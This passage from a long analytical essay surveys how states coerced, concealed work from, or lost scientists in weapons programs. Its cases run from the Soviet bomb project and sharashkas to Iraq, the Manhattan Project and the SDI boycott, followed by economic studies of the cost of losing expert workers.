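Holloway maintains that physicists could refuse to join the Soviet bomb project as long as they did not say why in public. Sakharov turned down invitations in 1946 and 1947. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* attributes this to his love of fundamental physics and his attachment to his teacher, Igor Tamm. Then in June 1948 the government assigned Tamm himself to study the hydrogen bomb and put Sakharov in his group. In a passage quoted by Sakharov.space, Sakharov wrote that this time "nobody bothered to ask my consent."

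In his memoirs, excerpted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, Sakharov says that he had no real choice about taking part in the bomb project but threw himself into the work of his own accord. He found the physics superb and felt certain that the country needed the bomb. The American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb* quotes him as feeling like a soldier in a scientific war. It also lists what he received after the successful 1953 test, including a Stalin Prize and a luxurious country house.

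Moral doubts came late to Soviet physicists. Holloway says they felt that the Americans bore the real responsibility, having built and used the bomb first. Sakharov began to think about his own responsibility at a test in 1955, when he saw birds writhing on the ground with their eyes burned out. He stayed in the program until 1968.

The state could also train more physicists. The physicist Boris Ioffe, in *Landau's Theoretical Minimum, Landau's Seminar, ITEP in the Beginning of the 1950's*, recalls that in 1947 Moscow University ordered him and several friends to switch from theoretical to nuclear physics. They argued with the dean for a month and gave in. At his first job, in 1950, he found his assignment dull and read new American papers on quantum theory instead. He was still doing this, and nobody had stopped him, when an order came from the top to design a reactor within a few weeks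 for making tritium, a hydrogen bomb ingredient. The institute put every theorist on it. Ioffe went on designing reactors for years and came to think that the forced transfer had been lucky. Some young engineers drafted into weapons work against their will may also come to accept it.

### How Beria checked the work

Beria knew no physics and suspected the scientists might be fooling him. When they started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was running. Later a physicist showed him a piece of plutonium and invited him to feel its warmth. Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. At the first bomb test, he asked a physicist who had watched American tests in 1946 whether this one looked the same.

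That last question was a good one because Beria could make the comparison without understanding the science. He could make other comparisons too. He knew from intelligence reports what the Americans had done, and the project gave similar tasks to separate groups so that officials could compare the results. Kozhevnikov thinks Kapitsa saw this duplication as a waste of scarce people.

Duplication is less useful when the groups disagree and the person in charge cannot tell who is right. Landau's group and its backup disagreed about the stability problem, and the project could not wait for an ordinary scientific debate, so officials called a meeting of several days led by the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh. The KGB general in charge of weapons development then ordered everyone to accept Keldysh's opinion, which favored Landau. The general did not have to understand the mathematics himself, as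 long as he could find an expert who did and would tell him the truth. A leader with one competent loyalist in each specialty could check a good deal of unwilling work this way.

Expertise gave scientists some protection. When a Communist Party group investigated the weapons physicist Lev Altshuler for defending genetics, which the government had condemned, Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed him. Beria asked, "You really need him?" and left Altshuler alone. But Altshuler was working on the bomb, and his usefulness might not have protected him if he had refused to work on it.

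Fear also did harm. The project's most secret document, a sheet of graph paper showing the geometry of the first hydrogen bomb, disappeared at one institute, probably because someone threw it out with other drafts. The ministry's head of security spent nearly an hour with the institute's security chief, who shot himself the following Monday. Fear did not make the schedule realistic either. Kurchatov first promised a bomb by 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that it would be late. The project fell two years behind, but it looked remarkably fast from outside because American intelligence had expected it to take even longer.

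### The sharashkas

A sharashka was a prison where scientists and engineers did technical work under police guard. The early ones held engineers who had trained before the revolution. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* explains that the Bolsheviks, who distrusted these engineers but needed their experience, accused them of sabotage and made them work on weapons and industrial projects. In 1929 the police arrested the aircraft designer Nikolai Polikarpov. He and another prisoner, Dmitri Grigorovich, designed the I-5 fighter, which flew in April 1930. The government freed both men in 1931.

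A larger system grew out of Stalin's terror of 1937 and 1938. The police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, in October 1937, and later asked him to list the specialists he would need to design a bomber. According to Leonid Kerber, an engineer who was in prison with him, Tupolev named only people he believed were already prisoners, because he feared the police would arrest anyone else he listed. Sergei Korolev, who would later lead the Soviet space program, joined Tupolev's bureau in 1940. He had earlier been a prisoner at a gold mine in the far east of Siberia, where he lost most of his teeth to scurvy.

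A sharashka was comfortable compared with the mine. Prisoners had clean beds, enough food and technical books. They might be released if their work succeeded, and could be sent back to the camps if they refused to do it. Glover discusses Solzhenitsyn's refusal to take part in a lie. Solzhenitsyn spent part of his sentence in a sharashka near Moscow that worked on scrambling telephone calls, and went from there to a labor camp in 1950. In his novel *In the First Circle*, a mathematician turns down a job in cryptography and accepts the camp.

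The main aviation sharashka had four design teams. Vladimir Petlyakov's team designed the Pe-2 dive bomber, and the Soviet Union built more than 11,000 of them. Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2 bomber, and more than 2,000 were built. The other two teams' aircraft never went into mass production. The authorities released Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in July 1941, soon after Germany invaded.

Two successful aircraft out of four is a respectable result, but it is hard to say what the prison contributed. These men had designed good aircraft before their arrests, and Tupolev did so again after his release. Korolev did his most important work after his release in 1944, including the rocket that launched the first satellite. The historian Asif Siddiqi treats the sharashkas as part of the wider history of Soviet specialists. Engineers in free design bureaus also had to fear arrest, which complicates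 any comparison with them. Any assessment also has to count the specialists who were executed instead of being put to work. The police shot the director and chief engineer of Korolev's institute in January 1938. Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* describes the execution in 1937 of Lev Shubnikov, a pioneer of low-temperature physics, who was 36.

A bigger difficulty in applying the sharashka example to a replacement weapon is that Tupolev's engineers objected to being in prison, but most did not object to building bombers, especially after the German invasion. They had chosen this work as free men, and many shared the cause. An engineer who objects to the weapon itself has a motive to sabotage it that Petlyakov never had.

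An aircraft also has to fly, so its designers can deceive people only to a limited extent. Deception is easier in work that is harder to test. *Although Gulag science did not apparently possess the lethal character* (2018) reposts the abstract of a study of medical research in Stalin's camps. The study found that the scientists had to produce results that pleased their administrators.

### The German specialists

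In the early hours of October 22, 1946, Soviet forces in occupied Germany rounded up about 2,500 German specialists and put them on trains to the Soviet Union with their families, more than 6,000 people in all. Many of the specialists had worked on aircraft, and perhaps 200 on rockets. The best known of the rocket engineers was Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on guidance under von Braun.

The Germans were most useful at the start. In the autumn of 1947 they helped Soviet crews launch captured and rebuilt V-2s, and two of them traced a guidance fault that was throwing the missiles off course. Most of Gröttrup's group then worked on an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, where they designed longer-range missiles that the Soviet Union never built. Officials passed their reports and ideas to Soviet engineers but told the Germans almost nothing about Korolev's program. As Korolev's staff learned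 to manage without them, the Germans had less to do. Nearly all the rocket specialists had gone home by the end of 1953, after a period away from sensitive work that left their knowledge out of date.

Most of the Germans who worked on uranium had come earlier, in 1945, and not all were forced. Holloway puts their number at about 200. Nikolaus Riehl, who ran production of uranium metal for the reactors, was the only German to receive the Soviet Union's highest honor. Others worked on enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium 235. Peter Thiessen's group developed porous barriers for one enrichment method, which produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, two years after the first Soviet bomb test. Max Steenbeck's group, which included the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, developed a fast-spinning centrifuge that eventually replaced the barrier method.

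Kurchatov wrote in his notes of a meeting on January 25, 1946, that Stalin asked how the German scientists had benefited the country. Somebody at the meeting also questioned whether Kapitsa and three other Soviet physicists were working for the good of the Motherland. The Germans' loyalty mattered less because the plan was to learn from them and send them home. The Soviet authorities moved Steenbeck's group to a Leningrad factory, where Soviet engineers took over the centrifuge, and then kept the Germans on unclassified work until 1956. Zippe later rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia.

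Captive experts made themselves replaceable by teaching their successors, and they had some reason to cooperate if this was the quickest way home. Working side by side also transfers tacit knowledge. But the teaching took several years, so a leader in a hurry would have to rely on the captives' own work.

### Shahristani and Jafar

Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist trained in Canada, was a senior scientist at Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission. Security police arrested him in December 1979, after he criticized the government's persecution of its opponents, and tortured him for 22 days. By his own account, Saddam Hussein's half-brother Barzan al-Tikriti, who ran the intelligence service, later offered to free him if he helped build an atomic bomb. Shahristani refused. He spent more than 11 years in prison, much of that time in solitary confinement, and escaped in February 1991 during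 the confusion of the Gulf War. He later became Iraq's oil minister.

Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had trained in Britain, protested to Saddam about Shahristani's arrest. The police detained Jafar in early 1980 and held him for about 20 months. According to some accounts, guards tortured other prisoners in front of him. The government released him in September 1981, and he took charge of its secret effort to enrich uranium.

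Prison did not make Shahristani work on the weapons program, and it may not be the only reason Jafar did. In June 1981, while Jafar was in detention, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Jafar has since presented the program as a response to that attack, so patriotism may have moved him as much as fear did. He gave this account after the regime had lost, when he had a reputation to protect, and nobody can now separate the two motives.

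Neither man's detention determined the program's outcome. The government lost one chemist when Shahristani refused, and it recruited others. Jafar's team relied mainly on large electromagnetic separators, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and later described publicly. By January 1991 they had produced little more than a kilogram of enriched uranium, nearly all of it far below weapons grade. A bomb needed many times that amount of much purer material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government also ordered a crash effort to build a single bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. Allied bombing interrupted both efforts, and inspectors dismantled the program after the war.

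The program had been running for nearly ten years when the war ended it. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer blames much of the slow progress on a weak state and questions how firmly Saddam controlled his scientists. Saddam had far less information for checking their work than Beria, who had American designs and several groups of scientists to compare.

Fear among Saddam's subordinates made this worse. *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, is based partly on interviews with captured Iraqi officials. In it, one official says the leaders of the commission that developed weapons were so afraid of Saddam that they promised him weapons they knew Iraq could not build. When he asked about progress, they showed him fake plans and designs. This is one official's allegation, but it is easy to believe of a government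 that had jailed its best nuclear scientists.

In Germany, fear may have had the opposite effect, discouraging physicists from proposing a bomb at all. Saddam's officials already had their orders, so promising success was safer than admitting they could not deliver it. Engineers ordered to build a replacement weapon would be in the Iraqi position, and might tell the leader it was ready when it was not. The leader could check by demanding a demonstration, which is much easier to arrange with a drone than with an atomic bomb.

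## The historical record: secrecy and refusal in American weapons programs

Iraq and the Soviet Union arrested scientists they needed. The United States built the first atomic bomb with mostly willing workers, the majority of whom did not know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, divided the work to keep the bomb secret from other countries, and as a side effect few workers knew enough to object. Forty years later, thousands of American scientists publicly refused money from a weapons program that the president had announced on television.

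### How Groves divided the work

Groves let workers know only what their jobs required and discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, only Groves knew about the entire project.

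Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that about 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. *Life* magazine guessed in August 1945 that a few dozen of them had understood the whole project and perhaps a thousand more had known that it involved atoms. Even if ten times as many had known about the atoms, more than 90% of the workers had not. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, recalled asking at his job interview what he would be doing and being told only that it was secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard radio reports about Hiroshima.

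Turnover was also high. On his blog Restricted Data (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project employed about 485,000 people in all, assuming that about 17 percent of the workforce turned over each month. At that rate, the project needed roughly 20,000 replacements a month near its peak. Construction workers probably left much more often than physicists did, but if a few hundred easily replaced workers had quit on principle, Groves would hardly have noticed.

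The scientists disliked the rules because they were used to sharing ideas. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on weekly talks where senior scientists could discuss one another's problems, and Groves allowed the talks inside the laboratory's fence. Secrecy kept most of the workforce from knowing the project's purpose, but the physicists who were hardest to replace, and whose joint refusal might have stopped the project, knew they were building a bomb.

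### The calutron operators

At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, 1,152 machines called calutrons enriched uranium. Each sent electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field inside a vacuum chamber. The lighter uranium-235 followed a tighter curve than uranium-238, so the machine could collect the two separately.

Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the calutron, had allowed only people with doctorates to run it at Berkeley. Oak Ridge was short of labor, so it hired young women, many just out of high school. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, they sat at control panels and adjusted knobs to keep the output as high as possible. Nobody told them they were separating isotopes or that the material was uranium. Their supervisors said only that the work was vital to the war effort.

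The women produced more than Lawrence's scientists did. According to the National Archives' *The Calutron Girls*, Lawrence was so surprised that he proposed a friendly contest, which his scientists lost. The Department of Energy explains that when something went wrong, the scientists kept adjusting the dials and looking for the cause, while the women called a supervisor. The women also had a better touch with the controls.

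The contest measured only the routine operation of machines that scientists had already designed and that the women could not have invented. But it shows that people can work just as well without knowing a weapon's purpose. Once Lawrence's team had put their knowledge into a control panel and a set of instructions, a high school graduate could do a job that had required a doctorate, and the project could replace any operator who left.

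Keeping workers ignorant did more harm when their work required them to solve problems. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who processed calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. After he got permission to tell them, they began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision. They had completed three problems in the previous nine months, and they completed nine in the next three. Feynman also took charge of the group and reorganized its work, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. Still, keeping software engineers ignorant of what they are building may slow and worsen their work more than it would for factory staff.

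Explore Oak Ridge reports that even after Hiroshima, many calutron operators did not realize how they had contributed. They had agreed to help with the war, but they never had the chance to decide whether to help build an atomic bomb.

### Meitner and Rotblat

Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of fission, fled Germany for Sweden in 1938. In 1943 she turned down an invitation to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, accepted. Meitner could refuse fairly safely because she was in a neutral country and had not joined the project. Her refusal did not noticeably delay the bomb, since other physicists could do the work.

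Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team. He thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. By his own account, quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he was unhappy about the work but continued because the Germans might find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project long before, he resigned and returned to England.

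American security officers nearly stopped Rotblat from leaving the project. They had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and some of his belongings disappeared on the train journey home, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), which quotes his 1985 essay on his departure. The authorities also told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. He told colleagues he was leaving for a personal reason, his worry about his wife in Poland.

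Rotblat was ordered to keep quiet, so his departure could not encourage others to follow. Writers often call him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. He is the only well-documented one, but anyone else who left for that reason would probably have received the same order.

### Why so few others left

Germany never had a large bomb program, but scientists in the United States continued to fear one. Allied investigators found convincing evidence of its absence only in late 1944, and many people at Los Alamos did not hear about the finding. That explains why they stayed through the winter, but not why they stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

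Rotblat asked his former colleagues why they had stayed on the project and gave their answers in his essay. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they discussed its use. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with the bomb.

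He had an obvious reason to see the issue as a moral one, and his colleagues were explaining themselves after the fact. But Robert Wilson, who led a division at Los Alamos, gave a similar account of himself. Decades later, he said that leaving after the German surrender had not occurred to him, and that he wished it had. Everyone was working toward the first bomb test, which came ten weeks after the surrender.

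Because the United States was still at war with Japan, it is impossible to know how many would have stayed out of curiosity alone. A leader who orders a replacement weapon against one stated enemy could similarly keep the staff working by naming another when the first is gone.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Some scientists stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a report arguing against a surprise attack on Japan. They predicted that it would damage trust in the United States and start an arms race, and suggested demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island first. Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but was unable to see him. Within days, a panel of four senior scientists that included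 Oppenheimer and Lawrence advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Officials who did not want Franck's advice could therefore rely on equally eminent experts.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had signed Franck's report, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its terms for Japan and Japan had refused to surrender. In a letter accompanying an earlier version, Szilard pointed out that people condemned Germans for not protesting against the Nazis' immoral acts, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for keeping silent.

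The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated July 17 and has 70 signatures, including Szilard's. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, counts more than 150, which may include signatures on similar petitions at Oak Ridge. Mitchell also says that a poll of scientists found over 80 percent in favor of a demonstration. However, the most popular answer was a "military demonstration in Japan," and some who chose it may have meant an attack on a military target.

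Szilard sent the petition through official channels, from the physicist Arthur Compton to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols and then to Groves, who did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson was away, so an assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The public did not learn of it at the time because Groves had classified it.

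Truman would probably have used the bomb even if he had read the petition. His advisers had already considered a demonstration, and the signers had not threatened to stop work. Such a threat would have come too late, since the first test had taken place the day before the petition. The Chicago laboratory had done much of its essential work in 1942 and 1943, when its scientists were learning how to make plutonium. If the same 70 people had refused together then, they might have delayed the plutonium bomb by months. But in 1943 they were afraid of Germany, and nobody was proposing to bomb a Japanese city. Weapons staff have the most leverage early in a project, when they know little about how the weapon will be used.

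### A public refusal: the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, researched lasers, satellites and other means of destroying missiles in flight. In 1985 its Innovative Science and Technology office offered grants to universities. Its director, James Ionson, told university researchers that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*.

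That remark gave physicists a reason to refuse even if the program could easily replace their labor. Sharp's list of the sources of power begins with authority, and SDI officials were openly seeking it. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds," which Thomsen (2018) reprints in full in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. The signers called a reliable defense of the population technically infeasible, warned of an arms race and restrictions on academic freedom, and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to oppose the program. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that they could have refused the money silently if that had been their only aim.

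By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge to refuse Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) funding, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Science for the People's *Science and the Military* later gave an American total of more than 7,000, including 57 percent of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by September 1985.

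Support was weaker among people closer to the work. The head of Cornell's electrical engineering department estimated that a fifth to a quarter of its faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts, Physics Today reported. Staff at government and industrial laboratories usually could not choose who funded them, so a pledge might have meant resigning. More than 2,100 of them instead signed a letter to Congress that expressed doubts about the program but did not commit them to stop working on it.

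Physicists as a whole also accepted some of the research. A pollster working for a group that opposed SDI interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They opposed deploying the system by 62 to 23 percent but favored basic laboratory research by 77 to 21 percent.

### Did the program lack staff?

In October 1987, an SDI spokesman said the boycott had had "absolutely no impact." When asked whether the program had turned to less capable researchers, the spokesman called the question hypothetical. Ionson, who had once wanted the country's most brilliant minds for the program, said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one." In Kremer's O-ring model, by contrast, two less skilled workers cannot replace one highly skilled worker.

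In 1985 Ionson's office received about 3,000 inquiries from researchers. Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO* reports that by 1988 the office had money for about 550 contracts, which supported some 2,200 people. Half of the contracts were in universities. If every inquiry had come from a suitable applicant, the office could have lost four fifths of them and still placed every contract. Many were surely not suitable, but the margin was large. The office also received only 3 percent of SDI's budget. Most of the program's work was applied research and engineering, and much of it was done at companies and national laboratories.

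Some researchers took Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) money without caring much about missile defense. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, used it for research on growing semiconductor crystals. A program that can divide its needs into ordinary research problems can also recruit people who don't believe in its goal.

Refusals by insiders with rare skills should have hurt weapons programs the most. David Parnas, an expert on military software, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day. He argued that nobody could make the system's software trustworthy, and wrote that the program would end if everyone who knew this refused to take part. Peter Hagelstein, who designed the X-ray laser that helped inspire SDI, left the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in 1986, but the laboratory continued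 to work on the laser. He might have solved problems that his colleagues could not, but he had already given them the basic design.

Objectors also faced pressure, though it was mild compared with Rotblat's treatment or imprisonment in the Soviet Union. An army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered its staff to stop working with people who had signed the pledge, but withdrew the order after criticism. In 1986 the Pentagon's research chief, Donald Hicks, said professors were free to criticize the Pentagon's policies but he could choose not to fund those who did. The Pentagon then said he had been speaking hypothetically.

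### What the pledge achieved

The boycott did more to make people doubt SDI than to deprive it of staff. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the program's director, admitted in 1986 that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact." The petitions, critical technical studies and the laboratory letter gave skeptics in Congress evidence that experts did not believe the president's promises. For 1988, the program received about $3.6 billion of the $5.7 billion the administration had requested.

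That was still nearly four times what the government had spent on such research in 1983. The historian Sarah Bridger concludes that even this impressive mobilization could not stop the government from committing huge sums. She suggests that elite universities had lost their influence as defense research spread to other universities and to companies. Hymans (2016), reviewing her book *Scientists at War*, doubts that explanation and thinks Reagan's supporters would have ignored the scientists anyway, because their faith in the program did not depend on technical arguments.

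Gronlund (2023), who helped write the pledge, gives scientists more credit. In *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, she argues that expert opposition had weakened SDI politically before President Clinton canceled it in 1993. But the main reason for the program had already disappeared with the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the Pentagon continued to develop missile defenses under another name.

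In *Discursive Choices*, historian of science and technology Rebecca Slayton treats the boycott as a social movement. She argues that the organizers challenged military research at universities while presenting themselves in ways that fitted existing scientific institutions. This helps explain why their message carried weight, since thousands of physicists saying that a missile shield would let missiles through were speaking about their own subject. Engineers who publicly object to a replacement weapon would probably be believed if they said its authorization check was missing, but they would have no special authority on whether the leader should have such a weapon.

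### When people can work out the purpose

SDI's scientists could organize because the program's purpose was public. Staff in a secret program may have to infer its purpose from their own work, and some jobs reveal much more than others. A calutron operator could keep a needle in position without learning what was in the machine, whereas a physicist who calculated how much uranium would explode would almost certainly have realized that the work was for a bomb.

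Outsiders can make inferences too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing fission research, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A passage that appears to be from Groves's memoirs, reposted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information*, describes two lapses in secrecy. A magazine article hinted at the theory behind the plutonium bomb, and a congressman mentioned Hanford's importance while discussing a spending bill.

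Groves had wartime advantages that a peacetime leader would lack. Secrecy seemed normal, censors read Oak Ridge residents' letters, and officials could spend enormous sums without explaining them to the public. Nichols later told an interviewer for Voices of the Manhattan Project that the United States could not have kept such a large project secret in peacetime. But building a few hundred drones does not require new cities, as the Manhattan Project did, and many AI workers already sometimes do not know who funds their projects or how the military uses their models.

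Someone who writes the code that releases a weapon can see how many approvals it requires, but not whom the leader intends to attack. A leader could also hide the missing check by ordering a weapon that requires three approvals but has a test mode that requires none. Engineers often need such a mode to try out a system without assembling every official who would authorize its use, so they might build and test it with no reason to object. The leader would then need only a few loyal technicians to leave the replacement weapon's test mode switched on.

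## Statistical studies: what happens when experts are lost

Nobody has measured what a mass refusal does to a weapons project, but economists have measured a similar loss: the damage to an organization when skilled people leave suddenly for reasons unrelated to its performance. Ordinary resignations are poor evidence because people often leave projects that are already failing, so a simple comparison could make their departure look like the cause. Unexpected deaths and political purges avoid most of this problem.

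### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university scientists. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody. Allied bombing later destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two events to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings, following physics, chemistry and mathematics departments until 1980.

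When a department lost a tenth of its scientists, its research output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and was still behind decades later. Losing a tenth of its buildings cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output then recovered. If departments' output followed a bell curve, these losses would move a department ranked 50th out of 100 to about 58th and 52nd, respectively. Departments that lost star scientists did much worse, because stars attract other good scientists.

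This comparison may slightly overstate how much people matter relative to equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, point out that universities can readily buy basic laboratory equipment, which helps explain why bombed departments recovered. A uranium centrifuge plant would take much longer to replace. But Waldinger's result for the 1930s has a recent parallel. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that the loss of scientists, more than physical damage, explains why Ukraine has produced less research since the Russian invasion.

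Counts of research papers are only a loose guide to whether a government can build weapons. The government that dismissed these scientists also built the V-2, using engineers its army had recruited and paid. A weapons project that gets somewhat worse may still deliver a weapon, just as a department that drops eight places still does research. Waldinger's most striking finding, that output stayed lower for decades, would mean little to a leader who needs the weapon by June. The dismissals also drove some scientists to work for Germany's enemies, which a refusal at home would not do. Hans Bethe lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, and ten years later he was leading the theoretical work on the American atomic bomb.

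### What one death costs a small firm

Most people on a weapons program are more like employees of an ordinary firm than like professors. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to find about 34,000 small firms, with 14 employees on average, where a worker had died unexpectedly. They excluded deaths of workers who had been in the hospital or off sick for a long time in the previous five years, since the firms might have prepared for those losses. They compared each firm with a similar one where no worker had died.

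A year after the death, the firms were short by about a third of a worker on average. The gap was 0.12 of a worker after two years and too small to detect after three. Most firms therefore filled the post fairly quickly, but a new employee may not be able to do everything the old one did. Jäger and colleagues had no suitable data on what the firms produced, so they looked for signs of this in wages.

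The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent in the year after a coworker's death, and they became more likely to stay at the firm. A firm that could hire a perfect substitute at no cost would have no reason to treat them differently, so this suggests that experienced workers had become more valuable because newcomers were a poor or expensive substitute. Using a model of how firms set wages, Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 percent of that worker's annual salary. Surveys of employers usually put hiring and training costs at about one month's pay.

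The effect on wages was larger where few people in the local labor market did the same kind of job, which fits the staffing model's emphasis on scarcity. When a manager or highly skilled specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, presumably because they could do less without that person. Kremer's O-ring model predicts this sort of dependence.

Even at the highest estimate, replacing 30 integration engineers who each earn $200,000 would cost about $17 million, which a government could afford. But the German firms usually lost one person at a time and could still hire from the rest of the occupation. Jäger and colleagues also estimate that each additional hire costs a firm more than the one before. If 30 engineers refuse together, the leader has to fill 30 posts at once, and some of the obvious replacements will share the objection. The refusal may also give the remaining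 engineers a reason to quit, which a colleague's death did not give the German workers.

### Partners and stars

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied people whose work is closer to weapons design. They linked American patents to tax records from 1996 to 2012 and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had the same number of patent applications, and compared what happened to the two inventors' former co-inventors.

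Eight years after the death, the surviving partners earned about 4 percent less than the comparison group, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was down 15 percent. The loss was greatest for people who had worked together intensively. It also seemed to depend on how long they had done so, which suggests that partners learn to work together over several projects. A team that breaks up loses this shared experience, even if each replacement is as able as the person who left.

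The dead inventors' other coworkers suffered no comparable decline, so the damage did not spread through the firm. This is discouraging for an engineer who hopes to stop a project by leaving it. It also suggests that a leader might limit the damage from a refusal by moving over a contractor's existing team from another weapon. That team would already have shared experience, which the same number of excellent individual recruits would have to build up.

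A few experts might be a far greater loss than most. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent medical and biological researchers in the United States who died suddenly while still active. On average, each had written papers with 47 other medical school researchers. After the deaths, these coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

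Azoulay and colleagues first considered whether the coauthors declined because they had lost a useful patron. Coauthors of stars who were well connected to the agency that funds most of this research declined no more than others. Close and recent collaborators did only slightly worse than others, a difference that could easily be chance, so the loss of a teammate was not the main explanation either. Coauthors who worked on similar questions declined most, which points to the loss of the star's ideas. Among inventors, by contrast, close collaboration mattered a great deal. This may be because the stars influenced many people, while an ordinary inventor mainly helped a regular partner.

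A fall of 5 to 8 percent is surprisingly small for the loss of someone supposedly irreplaceable, and a later study suggests that stars are even more replaceable. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the narrow fields in which 452 star scientists were working when they died. Former collaborators then published 20.7 percent fewer papers in those fields, but researchers who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Within five years, this increase had made up for the whole decline.

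Many of the newcomers came from other fields, and their papers were especially likely to be highly cited. They had apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist on their own subject. Few of the stars had the power to keep them out, since only three of the 452 sat on grant panels in their last five years and another three edited journals. Losing a dominant expert can therefore help a field if that expert has been discouraging better approaches, and the same might be true of a weapons project.

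These results give limited support to Alex Turner's bet that Google could not do without a few of its stars. Waldinger's departments suffered because stars attract talent, and losing them could hurt an AI company in the same way. But other people took up the work in the stars' fields, as OpenAI and xAI would have done if Google had refused the Pentagon. A secret weapons program is less open to newcomers, who need a security clearance before they can learn what the problem is. Five years is also a long time to wait. Losing a star could seriously disrupt a project in the first months, and none of these studies measures output closely enough to rule that out.

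### Knowledge that documents do not convey

Tacit knowledge could make weapons experts harder to replace than the average inventor. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. If countries stopped designing these weapons and the last designers trained no successors, the weapons would be uninvented in a limited sense, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat some of the original work.

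Scientists underestimated this kind of knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

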